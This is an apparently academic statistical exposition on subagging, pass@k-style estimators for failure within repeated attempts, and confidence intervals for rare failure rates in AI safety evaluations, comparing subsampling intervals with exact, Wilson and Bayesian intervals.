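Averaging over subsamples changes a statistic that jumps at a threshold, such as a pass/fail verdict. Suppose a developer releases a model only if its observed failure rate is at most 1%. With 1,000 items, a model with 10 failures passes and a model with 11 does not, although one extra failure is little evidence that the second model is worse. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 1%, it passes about half of all large evaluations. The verdict, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then has a variance of about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and adding items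 does not reduce it.

Subagging replaces this verdict with the share of subsamples that pass. Bühlmann and Yu analyse the same kind of rule, in which a mean is compared with a cut-off. Let t be the limit, σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of a single score, and Z = √n(p-hat − p)/σ the error of the full-sample rate in standard errors. For large n, Z is approximately standard normal. With half-samples, the argument has four steps:

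1. The full sample passes if p-hat ≤ t. When p = t, this means Z ≤ 0, which has probability 1/2.
2. Given the data, the rate in a random half-sample is approximately normal around p-hat, with variance σ²(1/b − 1/n). For b = n/2 this equals σ²/n.
3. The share of half-samples that pass is therefore about Φ(√n(t − p-hat)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When p = t, the share is Φ(−Z).
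4. Since −Z is also standard normal, Φ(−Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A uniform variable on that range has variance 1/12.

Smoothing reduces the variance of the verdict to a third and leaves its mean at 1/2. The approximation works reasonably well even with ten expected failures. At n = 1,000 and p = 1%, the variance calculated from binomial probabilities is 0.24 for the original verdict and 0.08 for the smoothed one.

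Bühlmann and Yu derived the 1/12 for bagging. Their theorem for subagging gives only an upper bound, which is 1/8 for half-samples at the threshold. But Buja and Stuetzle show in *Observations on Bagging* that averaging over half-samples drawn without replacement gives nearly the same result as averaging over full-size bootstrap resamples. The results are close here because, as Step 2 shows, the resampled rate varies around p-hat with variance σ²/n in both cases.

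The exact limit for other subsample sizes follows from the overlap between subsamples. The variance of an average over all subsamples equals the average covariance between the verdicts of two randomly chosen ones. Two such subsamples share about b²/n items, so their failure rates have a correlation of b/n. Two normal variables with correlation ρ are both below their means with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Subtracting the 1/4 expected from independent verdicts leaves a variance of

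arcsin(b/n)/(2π).

This is 1/4 for b = n, 1/12 for b = n/2, and only 0.016 for b = n/10.

Small subsamples can smooth too much, so a smaller variance is not always an improvement. Bühlmann and Yu prove that if b/n goes to zero, the smoothed verdict approaches 1/2 for every true rate within a fixed number of standard errors of the limit. The verdict is then nearly the same for a model slightly below the limit as for one slightly above it. Subsampling intervals need a small b/n, but Bühlmann calls that a bad choice for subagging and recommends half-samples.

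The table shows the effect of b on the 1% rule. The shares are exact hypergeometric probabilities for an evaluation with 1,000 items.

| Failures in 1,000 | Verdict | Share of subsamples that pass, b = 500 | Share that pass, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pass | 100% | 92% |
| 8 | pass | 86% | 81% |
| 10 | pass | 62% | 74% |
| 11 | fail | 50% | 70% |
| 15 | fail | 15% | 55% |
| 20 | fail | 2% | 39% |

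The original verdict flips when the number of failures rises from 10 to 11, while the half-sample share falls from 62% to 50%. If the developer then releases every model with a share of at least 50%, the decision again changes abruptly, now between 11 and 12 failures.

Smoothing also has a drawback when the true rate is far from the limit. Bühlmann and Yu find that bagging reduces the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, when the true rate is within about 2.3 standard errors of the cut-off. They measure this error against the original rule's average verdict, not against the correct answer to whether p is below the limit.

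Statistics without a jump gain much less from averaging. Buja and Stuetzle show that for a broad class of smooth statistics, bagging changes the variance only by an amount of order 1/n², and sometimes increases it. Subagging can also increase bias, as it does for the square of a failure rate. On average, p-hat² exceeds p² by p(1 − p)/n, and averaging the squared rates of half-samples doubles that excess because each half-sample contains only n/2 items.

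### A smoothed verdict is not a probability of safety

The 86% in the table is the share of half-samples from one list of results that contain five failures or fewer. It is not the probability that the model meets the 1% limit. Over repeated evaluations, its expected value is the probability that a fresh evaluation with b items would pass.

That probability can be high for a model well above the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 2% passes a 100-item test about 40% of the time, because a pass allows up to one failure. It passes a 500-item test about 7% of the time. A tester could therefore make the model look safer by choosing smaller subsamples. For the same data with 15 failures, the smoothed verdict is 15% with b = 500 and 55% with b = 100.

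Even half-samples can give a reassuring result by chance. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 1%, about 13% of 1,000-item evaluations will have six or fewer failures. In each of those evaluations, more than 95% of half-samples will have a failure rate of 1% or less.

To calculate the probability that p is at most 1%, the tester needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, then after 15 failures in 1,000, the probability that p is at most 1% is about 5%. Half-samples approximate this kind of probability well when there are many failures, but the table shows that 15 are too few.

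### Failure within several attempts

An attacker can send the same harmful request many times, so a tester may want to know the probability that at least one of j attempts produces a failure. A common estimate of this probability is subagged, although testers rarely describe it that way. If each attempt at a prompt independently produces a failure with probability r, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)^j.

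Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator for the equivalent problem in programming, the probability that at least one of several generated programs is correct. They call the measure pass@k, and generated 200 programs per problem to estimate it for up to 100 attempts. Applied to failures, with c failures in m recorded attempts, the estimate is

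1 − C(m − c, j)/C(m, j).

Of the C(m, j) ways to choose j of the recorded attempts, C(m − c, j) contain no failure. The estimate is therefore the share of subsamples of size j that contain at least one failure. This is an average over all such subsamples, with each counted as 1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because any j of the m independent attempts are also independent attempts. The value of j defines the estimand, so it is not a setting to tune, unlike b in the pass/fail example.

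Suppose a prompt produces one failure in 100 attempts. A random subsample of 10 of those attempts includes the failure with probability 10/100, so the estimated chance of at least one failure in 10 attempts is 10%. For 50 attempts it is 50%. Inserting the observed failure rate of r = 1% into 1 − (1 − r)^j, where j is the number of attempts, gives 9.6% and 39.5% instead. Chen and colleagues warn that this simpler calculation is biased. The formula is concave in r, so random errors in the estimated r lower the result on average.

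The unbiased estimate can still be very uncertain. For 50 attempts it would have been 0% if the one failure had not occurred, and 75% if there had been a second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in business workflows, gives the exact variance for a single task. Writing h(c) for the estimate when there are c failures, it is

Σ h(c)² × P(c failures in m attempts) − (1 − (1 − r)^j)².

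At r = 1% and m = 100, the standard error is 9 percentage points for j = 10 and 32 percentage points for j = 50. If the tester observes no failures and uses r = 0, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too small.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends recording 2j to 4j attempts. The example with j = 50 meets that recommendation but still has a standard error of 32 points because it concerns a single prompt. The paper averages over whole benchmarks, where independent errors partly cancel. On 974 programming problems, the paper's worst-case 95% margin for this source of error is at most 2 points.

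The estimator also assumes that attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises applying it to several test cases for one submitted program, because the test cases are not repeated draws from the model. In a jailbreak test, 100 variations that an attacker refines one after another would also violate this assumption.

Averaging over sets of j attempts requires at least j recorded attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from fewer attempts by assuming that the failure probabilities of different prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their mean error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for inserting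 each request's observed rate r into 1 − (1 − r)^j. This improvement depends on the assumed distribution, whereas the subagged estimate needs no assumption about how prompts differ.

When there are several prompts, the tester has to compute the estimate for each prompt before averaging. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that applying the formula to the pooled rate generally gives a different quantity. If one of 100 prompts always produces a failure and the other 99 never do, the pooled rate is 1%, and for 50 attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The correct answer is 1%, because only one prompt can produce a failure. The same paper notes that inference about a wider population of tasks must also include the differences between tasks, which repeated attempts at the same tasks cannot reveal.

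### Intervals for subagged statistics

An interval for a subagged statistic needs the variance of the average over fresh data sets. Mentch and Hooker (2014), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, obtain it from the theory of U-statistics, since an average over all subsamples of size b is a U-statistic. With M random subsamples, the variance is approximately

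b² × ζ_1/n + ζ_b/M.

Here ζ_1 is the covariance between the results from two subsamples that share exactly one item, and ζ_b is the variance of one subsample's result. The first term describes uncertainty from the choice of items, and the second computing noise. For a failure rate, ζ_1 is p(1 − p)/b², so the first term is the usual p(1 − p)/n.

To estimate ζ_1, Mentch and Hooker's algorithm picks one item, draws many subsamples that all contain it, and averages the results. It repeats this for other items and takes the variance of the averages. In most of their simulations, they used at least 500 subsamples for each chosen item.

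Their theorem assumes that the items are i.i.d., that b grows more slowly than √n, and that ζ_1 does not go to zero. For 1,000 items, √n is about 32, so half-samples of 500 are far outside the intended range. A failure rate and a pass/fail verdict also violate the condition on ζ_1 when b grows, because each item has less effect on the result. If b stays fixed as n grows, an older theorem by Hoeffding requires only that ζ_1 is positive.

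These conditions matter for the smoothed verdict. At the threshold, its limiting distribution with half-samples is uniform, not normal, so a normal interval makes little sense. The standard error is √(1/12), or 29 points, so a 95% normal interval would extend 1.96 standard errors, or 57 points, either side of the estimate.

Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, use the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how strongly each item influences the results. For item i, let Cov_i be the covariance, across subsamples, between the result and an indicator of whether the subsample contains i. The estimated variance is

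((n − 1)/n) × (n/(n − b))² × Σ Cov_i².

Wager and Athey prove that this formula gives the usual variance estimate when the statistic is a plain average. For a failure rate, Cov_i is (1 − b/n)(x_i − p-hat)/(n − 1), and substituting it into the formula gives p-hat(1 − p-hat)/(n − 1). With 30 failures in 1,000 items, the standard error is again 0.54 percentage points.

That result assumes enough subsamples to make computing noise negligible. With few subsamples, each estimated covariance contains random error, which inflates the variance estimate when the covariances are squared. For a failure rate measured on n items with M subsamples, the estimated variance is too large by a factor of about 1 + n/M. The 200 subsamples in the example would make it six times too large and give a standard error of 1.3 points. Wager and Athey cite earlier advice to use about as many subsamples as there are items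 and to account for this bias. Without a correction, M = n would still double the estimated variance.

Even with a correct variance, the interval may miss the quantity the tester cares about. Mentch and Hooker state that their intervals are for the expected subagged prediction, which may differ from the truth. Wager and Athey object that the small subsamples in Mentch and Hooker's theorem can leave a random forest with too much bias for a valid interval around the truth. Their own theorem allows larger subsamples but adds conditions on how the trees are built and how smoothly the true outcome varies. In one of their simulations, with 500 observations, the nominal 95% interval covered the truth 95% of the time with two input variables and 85% of the time with thirty.

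For a failure rate, and for failure within j attempts, the expected subagged value equals the estimand, so this bias does not arise. For a smoothed verdict, the expected value is the chance that a b-item evaluation passes. A tester who wants to know whether p is below 1% learns more from a confidence interval for p. With 8 failures in 1,000 items, 86% of half-samples pass, but the exact 95% interval for p runs from 0.35% to 1.57%, so the data are compatible with a failure rate well above the 1% limit.

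## Subsampling intervals when failures are rare

With 200 failures in 2,000 items, a subsampling interval is almost the same as the Wald interval. But safety evaluations often find only a handful of failures, or none, and the subsampling interval then performs much worse, even when the items are i.i.d. The coverage figures for failure rates below are calculated from the binomial and hypergeometric distributions.

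### No failures at all

If a model passes all n items, p-hat is zero and so is the failure rate in every subsample. Both quantiles of the differences between them are then zero, so the interval is [0, 0], which misses the true failure rate unless that rate is zero.

A model with failure rate p passes all n items with probability (1 − p)^n, so

coverage ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p, the right-hand side is close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. It is 63% with one expected failure and 86% with two. Coverage of 95% requires np to be at least −ln(0.05), or about three expected failures. With 1,000 items, the true rate must be at least 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the evaluation needs about 3,000 items for 95% coverage to be possible.

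This limit holds for every subsample size, nominal level and rescaling of the differences, because the differences are all zero and stay zero when rescaled. The Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap interval also shrink to a single point, but the exact binomial interval runs from 0% to 0.37% after no failures in 1,000 items.

### A ceiling on the upper limit

A few failures are enough to give the interval some width, but its upper limit is still too low. That limit comes from the 2.5% quantile of the subsample rates, which can be written r_low:

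upper limit = p-hat + √(b/n) × (p-hat − r_low).

A subsample can't have a negative failure rate, so r_low is at least zero, and

upper limit ≤ p-hat × (1 + √(b/n)).

This ceiling does not depend on the nominal level, so a tester who asks for a 99.9% interval instead of a 95% one gets the same maximum. Drawing more subsamples doesn't raise it either.

Suppose a model fails on 3 of 1,000 items and the tester uses subsamples of 100. The hypergeometric distribution gives the share of subsamples that contain 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures.

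| Failures in the subsample | Share of subsamples | Subsample rate | Difference from p-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0% | −0.3 points |
| 1 | 0.243 | 1% | +0.7 points |
| 2 | 0.027 | 2% | +1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3% | +2.7 points |

Nearly three quarters of the subsamples contain no failures, so the 2.5% quantile is zero failures, a rate of 0%. Just under 97.5% of them (97.2%) contain at most one, so the 97.5% quantile is two failures, a rate of 2%. Subtracting p-hat from each rate, multiplying the differences by √(100/1,000) = 0.316, and subtracting the results from p-hat gives an interval from −0.24% to 0.39%.

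The exact interval for the same data runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, so the subsampling interval's upper limit is less than half the exact one. The subsampling interval is also longer on the wrong side. It extends 0.54 percentage points below the estimate and only 0.09 above it, whereas the exact interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

The ceiling limits coverage. With b = 100 and n = 1,000, the upper limit after k failures is at most 1.316 × k/1,000. If the true rate is 0.3%, the interval can contain it only when the evaluation produces at least three failures, which happens 58% of the time. At a true rate of 0.5%, the interval needs at least four failures, which happens 74% of the time, and at 1% it needs at least eight, which happens 78% of the time. These percentages are upper bounds on coverage because the interval can also lie entirely above the true rate, but actual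 coverage is within half a percentage point of each. Almost all the intervals that miss therefore lie below the true rate and make the model look safer than it is.

### How many failures a subsample needs

The upper limit exceeds p-hat by at most p-hat × √(b/n). For small rates, the standard error of p-hat is about √(p-hat/n), so this ceiling is about √(b × p-hat) standard errors, where b × p-hat is the average number of failures in a subsample. In the example, b × p-hat is 0.3, so the upper limit is at most about 0.55 standard errors above the estimate, compared with 1.96 for the Wald interval.

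The upper limit stays at the ceiling as long as at least 2.5% of the subsamples contain no failure. When b is a small share of n, the number of failures in a subsample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the share without any is e^(−b × p-hat). This share falls below 2.5% when

b × p-hat > −ln(0.025) = 3.7.

A subsample must therefore contain more than about 3.7 failures on average for the lower quantile to be above zero. For subsamples of 100 from 1,000 items, that is about 37 failures among the 1,000. The exact number is 35, which is lower because the tester draws without replacement. With 34 failures, 2.6% of subsamples contain none, and with 35 failures, 2.3% do.

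Meeting this condition is necessary for a good interval but not sufficient. When the number of failures rises from 34 to 35, the lower quantile jumps from zero failures to one and the upper limit falls from 4.48% to 4.29%, so one more failure makes the model look safer. The exact upper limit for 35 failures is about 4.8%. If the true rate is 3.5%, the subsampling interval's upper limit is below it in about 7% of evaluations, rather than the intended 2.5%.

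The condition is also hard to meet at theoretically recommended subsample sizes. Bertail and Politis balanced the two main errors of subsampling by making b proportional to n^(2/3). If b equals n^(2/3) and the true rate is 1%, the evaluation needs about 7,100 items for a subsample to have 3.7 expected failures. At a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 224,000.

### Rare failures in a large evaluation

Statisticians study rare events by letting the event probability p shrink as the number of observations n grows. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, assumes that p goes to zero while the expected number of events, np, goes to infinity. Under this assumption, the variance of the estimated regression coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the number of observations. A very large data set with few events may therefore contain little information.

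When failures are rare, the relative precision of a plain failure rate depends mainly on the expected number of failures, np, where n is the number of items and p is the failure rate. The standard error divided by the rate is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) for small p. Three expected failures give a relative standard error of about 58% whether the evaluation has 1,000 items or a million.

The Wald interval's coverage on the full evaluation approaches 95% as the expected number of failures, np, goes to infinity, because the number of failures becomes approximately normal. Subsampling also requires the expected number of failures in a subsample, bp, to go to infinity, because its quantiles come from sets of b items.

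Suppose instead that bp settles at some fixed value λ while np keeps growing and b/n goes to zero. The full-sample error, measured in standard errors, becomes normal. The subsample error keeps the shape of a Poisson distribution with mean λ. If h is the 2.5% quantile of that distribution, the upper limit is (λ − h)/√λ standard errors above p-hat, and the chance that the true rate lies above it approaches

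Φ((h − λ)/√λ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This chance should be 2.5%. The table shows its limiting value for several λ.

| Expected failures per subsample, λ | 2.5% quantile, h | Chance that p is above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0 | 4.2% |
| 3.6 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 3.8 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 2.9% |
| 30 | 20 | 3.4% |

The chance falls to nearly the right level just before λ reaches 3.7, then more than doubles when the quantile jumps to one failure. At λ = 30 it is still above 2.5%. The jumps become smaller as λ grows and disappear only in the limit.

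An evaluation can therefore have many failures and still produce a poor subsampling interval. Suppose a developer tests a model with a 0.1% failure rate on a million items and uses subsamples of 1,000. The evaluation has about 1,000 failures, more than enough for a Wald interval. But each subsample has only one failure on average, so the true rate lies above the subsampling interval about 16% of the time.

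Wang points out that random sampling is likely to leave out rare events, so he keeps every event and only a random fraction of the non-events, then corrects for the unequal selection. If the reduced data still contain many more non-events than events, the estimated coefficients have the same limiting distribution as with the full data. This saves computing time when a tester wants to know which features of a prompt make failure more likely. The method doesn't help with a subsampling interval for the failure rate, because fixing the number of failures in each subsample removes the variation that the interval is supposed to measure.

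### Uniform validity

The theorem that justifies subsampling assumes that the failure rate p stays fixed as n grows, so these results don't contradict it. For any fixed p above zero, bp eventually becomes large. But for any n and b, some failure rates are small enough that bp is close to zero. Intervals are uniformly valid when their coverage approaches at least the nominal level for all the rates considered at once.

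Let J_b be the distribution of the rescaled error √b(p-hat_b − p) in an evaluation of b items, and J_n the corresponding distribution for n items. Romano and Shaikh show in *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* that subsampling has uniformly valid coverage if the largest gap between the two distribution functions goes to zero uniformly over all the distributions considered. They also prove a converse for the version of subsampling that centres the differences at the true parameter. If the gap doesn't go to zero uniformly, coverage fails for at least one nominal level. If the subsampling distributions of this version and the version a tester can compute become uniformly close, the converse holds for the computable version too.

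The gap between J_b and J_n is large when failures are rare. With p = 0.3% and b = 100, the rescaled error of a subsample can't be below −√b × p = −0.03, the value it takes when there are no failures. In the full evaluation of 1,000 items, the rescaled error is below −0.03 whenever there are two failures or fewer, which happens 42% of the time. Just below −0.03, J_b is therefore zero while J_n is 0.42. If p = 3/n and b/n goes to zero as n grows, the gap at the corresponding point stays at about 0.42.

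Romano and Shaikh give a more extreme example for the bootstrap, using a probability close to one. The equivalent example for rare failures is a failure rate so low that the evaluation finds no failures with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 items and δ = 0.1, that rate is about 0.01%. When there are no failures, the bootstrap interval contains only zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most δ. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero at any sample size. The same is true of subsampling intervals, which also contain only zero when there are no failures.

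The example also shows that a method can estimate a distribution well by one standard and still give poor intervals. Romano and Shaikh prove that the bootstrap distribution converges to the true one uniformly over all rates from 0 to 1, if the measure of closeness tolerates small shifts in the values. At very low rates, both distributions lie in a narrow range near zero, so they count as close. But coverage depends on which side of a quantile the error falls, and a tiny shift can move it to the other side. The bootstrap's coverage is uniformly valid if the failure rate is known to stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

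Subsampling also lacks uniform validity in some cases other than rare failures. *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2010) studies subsampling tests based on statistics whose limiting distribution jumps as a parameter changes. It shows that these tests often reject a true hypothesis at a rate above their nominal level, even as the sample size grows without bound.

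The finite-sample bound of Paul and Kuchibhotla also becomes weak when failures are rare. Their bound on the coverage error includes a discreteness term, the largest probability that the estimate takes any single value, which is zero for a continuous statistic. With 1,000 items and p = 0.3%, the most likely result is three failures, which has a probability of 22%, so the term is 22%. At p = 1% it is still 13%. The term can count twice for a two-sided interval, so at p = 0.3% the bound would guarantee only about 50% coverage for a nominal 95% interval, even if subsampling reproduced the true distribution perfectly. Actual coverage may be higher, but the bound doesn't rule out coverage this low.

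### Why the upper limit is too low

A subsampling interval assumes that p-hat varies around p the way the subsample rates, once rescaled, vary around p-hat. The standard error of a failure rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the rate itself. An evaluation that happens to find too few failures therefore underestimates both the rate and its uncertainty.

Three failures in 1,000 items are compatible with a true failure rate of 0.87%, the upper limit of the exact interval. At that rate, the standard error would be 0.29 points, so the observed 0.3% would be less than two standard errors below the truth. The standard error estimated from the data is only 0.17 points, which puts the upper limit 3.3 standard errors above the estimate. An interval based on the spread at rates near 0.3% therefore won't reach 0.87%.

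Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the same problem for the reverse percentile interval, a bootstrap interval that swaps the quantiles as the subsampling interval does. Politis and colleagues note this correspondence, under the name "hybrid percentile interval". When data have a long right tail, a good interval should extend further to the right, because the sample may have missed the large values in the tail. The resampled estimates are also skewed to the right, but subtracting their quantiles puts the interval's long side on the left.

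In one of Hesterberg's examples, an average of skewed data, a correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The middle 90% of the bootstrap distribution extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above, so it is asymmetric in the right direction but not by enough. Reversing this interval makes it longer below the estimate (1.81) than above it (1.43).

Hesterberg also used simulations to find how large a sample each of seven methods needs before a nominal 95% interval misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. For exponentially distributed data, the bootstrap t interval, which divides each difference by its own estimated standard error, needed about 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383, and the ordinary t interval 4,815. The reverse percentile interval needed the most, more than 8,000.

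Failure scores are much more skewed than exponential data. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, while a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a skewness of about 1/√p when p is small, or 10 at a failure rate of 1%. Under Hesterberg's approximation for the ordinary t interval, the required sample size grows with the square of the skewness, so for small p the interval needs about 1,100 expected failures. This is only a rough guide because the approximation assumes continuous data, while failure counts are whole numbers.

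### Larger subsamples

Increasing b puts more failures in each subsample, but after three failures, no choice of b can make the plain interval reach the exact upper limit. The exact limit is 2.9 times p-hat, while the plain interval's upper limit is at most p-hat × (1 + √(b/n)), which is always less than twice p-hat.

Larger subsamples also make the plain interval narrower. For three failures in 1,000 items, it runs from 0.09% to 0.51% with b = 500 and from 0.27% to 0.48% with b = 900. A subsample of 900 items usually contains two or three of the failures, so its rate varies less around p-hat than the rate of a 500-item subsample.

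The finite-population correction raises the ceiling to p-hat × (1 + √(b/(n − b))), which is twice p-hat for half-samples. After three failures, the corrected half-sample interval runs from 0% to 0.60%, which is close to the Wald interval of −0.04% to 0.64% and has the same weakness.

The variant that divides the quantiles by √n − √b has a higher ceiling, p-hat/(1 − √(b/n)). With half-samples this is 3.4 times p-hat, or 1.02% after three failures. Its coverage is 95% at a true rate of 0.3% and 96% at 0.5%. But its half-sample intervals are 2.4 times as wide as the corrected ones, even when failures are common. The interval still has zero width when there are no failures, so its coverage can't exceed 86% at a true rate of 0.2%.

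### Half-samples and skewness

A different approach is to choose b so that the subsample rates have the right shape. Babu (1992), in *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods*, calculates how skewed the distribution of a subsample mean is. If λ now stands for b/n, and the subsample means are standardised with the finite-population correction, their skewness is

(1 − 2λ)/√(λ(1 − λ))

times the skewness of the full-sample mean. For b = n/10 this factor is 2.7, so the subsampling distribution is far too skewed. For half-samples it is zero, because the items left out of a half-sample form another half-sample. If one half has a rate above p-hat, the other has a rate equally far below it, so the distribution is symmetric however skewed the data are.

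Babu solves 5λ² − 5λ + 1 = 0 to find the subsample size, as a fraction λ of the items, that makes the factor equal to one. The smaller solution is λ = (1 − 1/√5)/2, or about 0.28. For an average of suitable data, subsamples of about 28% of the items approximate the sampling distribution as accurately as the bootstrap does. However, the proof excludes data whose values fall on a grid, such as failure scores.

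Restoring the skewness also makes the upper limit worse. With b = 276, the corrected interval after three failures runs from 0.04% to 0.49%, compared with 0% to 0.60% for half-samples. The subsample rates are now correctly skewed to the right, but the interval reverses that skewness, so it extends further below the observed rate than above it. Half-samples give a better upper limit because their rates have no skewness to reverse.

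### Symmetric intervals

The ceiling does not apply to the symmetric variant, which uses the absolute differences. Politis and colleagues cite work by Peter Hall showing that symmetric bootstrap intervals can have better coverage than equal-tailed ones.

For three failures in 1,000 items with b = 100, 97.2% of subsamples have at most one failure, so the 95% quantile of the absolute difference is 0.7 points. After rescaling, the interval runs from 0.08% to 0.52%. This upper limit is better than 0.39% but still well below the exact limit.

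The next table compares the methods for 1,000 items.

| Method | Interval after 3 failures | Coverage at p = 0.3% | Coverage at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, b = 100 | −0.24% to 0.39% | 58% | 73% |
| Symmetric, b = 100 | 0.08% to 0.52% | 94% | 87% |
| Corrected, b = 276 | 0.04% to 0.49% | 80% | 73% |
| Corrected, b = 500 | 0% to 0.60% | 80% | 87% |
| Divided by √n − √b, b = 500 | −0.42% to 1.02% | 95% | 96% |
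| Wald | −0.04% to 0.64% | 80% | 87% |
| Exact binomial | 0.06% to 0.87% | 99% | 98% |

The symmetric interval's 94% coverage at p = 0.3% is mostly luck. After a single failure, 10% of subsamples contain it and have a rate of 1%, so the 95% quantile is 0.9 points and the upper limit is 0.38%, just high enough to include 0.3%. At a true rate of 0.4%, that limit is too low, and coverage drops to 88%. At 1%, coverage is 92%. Apart from the overly wide variant, the best subsampling methods therefore do about as well as the Wald interval, whose coverage is too low at these rates.

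### Studentizing

The remaining remedy is studentizing, which means dividing each difference by its own estimated standard error. This addresses the cause of the problem by allowing for a spread that changes with the rate. In Hesterberg's simulations, the bootstrap version of this method was the most accurate for skewed data.

Romano and Shaikh prove that studentized subsampling is uniformly valid for averages if extreme values contribute little to the variance, uniformly over all the distributions considered. Rare failures violate this condition. At a failure rate of p = 0.3%, a failure lies 18 standard deviations above the average score, and failures account for 99.7% of the variance. Both numbers rise as p falls. The condition holds if p stays above a fixed positive value, but the theorem doesn't give the number of items needed for a particular value.

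The method breaks down when a subsample contains no failures. Its estimated standard deviation, √(r(1 − r)) with r = 0, is then zero, so the studentized difference is a negative number divided by zero. With three failures in 1,000 items and b = 100, 73% of subsamples contain no failures. If the tester treats their studentized differences as minus infinity, the interval's upper limit becomes infinite and gives no information about how high the rate might be.

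Discarding the subsamples with no failures is worse. Every remaining subsample contains at least one failure, so its failure rate is at least 1%, well above the observed rate p-hat of 0.3%. The studentized differences are therefore all positive, and subtracting them moves both limits below p-hat. The interval runs from 0.09% to 0.18% and doesn't contain the observed rate. More complicated estimates can have a similar problem. Wang, Zhu and Ma (*Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression*, 2017) note that a regression estimate may not exist for some subsamples, and they set the estimate to zero in those cases so that its average error is defined.

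The lower quantile of the studentized differences is finite only when fewer than 2.5% of subsamples have no failures. With b = 100 and n = 1,000, that again takes 35 failures. Even then, the subsampling interval isn't as accurate as the bootstrap t interval. Babu shows that no subsample size reproduces the skewness of the studentized mean, because the two terms that describe it would require different values of b/n.

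## Intervals that remain valid when failures are few

A subsampling interval is unreliable when failures are few because its width depends on the observed failure rate, which may be far below the true one. The exact binomial, Wilson and Bayesian intervals instead compare the observed count with the counts that each possible failure rate would produce.

### The exact interval as an inverted test

Statisticians construct the exact interval by inverting a test, which means keeping every rate that the test does not reject with a 2.5% cut-off in each tail. After three failures in 1,000 items, the interval includes 0.5% because that rate would produce three or fewer failures 26% of the time. It excludes 0.9%, which would produce three or fewer only 2.1% of the time, and 0.05%, which would produce three *or more* only 1.4% of the time.

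Software finds the two limits directly as quantiles of beta distributions:

lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

With no failures, the lower limit is zero.

Coverage exceeds 95% partly because counts are whole numbers and partly because failures are rare. The lowest possible count is zero, which a model with failure rate p produces on n items with probability (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 items, this probability is above 2.5% for every rate below 0.37%. At those rates, no count is low enough to put the whole interval below the true rate. The interval can miss only by falling entirely above the true rate, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, so coverage is at least 97.5%.

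A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the full 5% error probability in one tail instead of splitting it between two. After three failures in 1,000 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.77%, compared with 0.87% for the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval.

### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval also inverts a test, but a normal one. It keeps every rate p for which p-hat lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, and it calculates the standard error at the candidate rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), not at p-hat. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

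(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²).

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the failure rate. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. With this prior, the rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution after k failures in n trials, and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of that distribution to the 97.5% quantile.

The table compares the three methods for 1,000 items, with coverage calculated from the binomial distribution.

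| Interval | After 0 failures | After 3 failures | Coverage at p = 0.001% | at 0.017% | at 0.1% | at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% to 0.37% | 0.06% to 0.87% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 99% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.11% to 0.87% | 0% | 84% | 92% | 97% |

The upper limits are almost identical, and the exact and Bayesian formulas for them differ only by one extra item without a failure. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals have higher lower limits, which make them narrower but also cause their low coverage. At a true rate of 0.1%, both miss whenever the evaluation finds three or more failures, because the interval then lies entirely above the true rate. This error makes a model look worse than it is. A tester who wants to show that a model is safe enough can therefore use the exact interval and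 get almost the same upper limit. The exact interval's coverage guarantee is needed when the tester wants to show that a model fails *at least* at a given rate.

The 0% in the table occurs because the Bayesian interval cuts off both tails. Even after no failures, the interval starts at 0.003%, so it can never contain a true rate of 0.001%. A one-sided Bayesian interval avoids this because it starts at zero. The one-sided Wilson bound is too low when there are no failures in 1,000 items. It is 0.27%, but a model with that failure rate passes all 1,000 items 6.7% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

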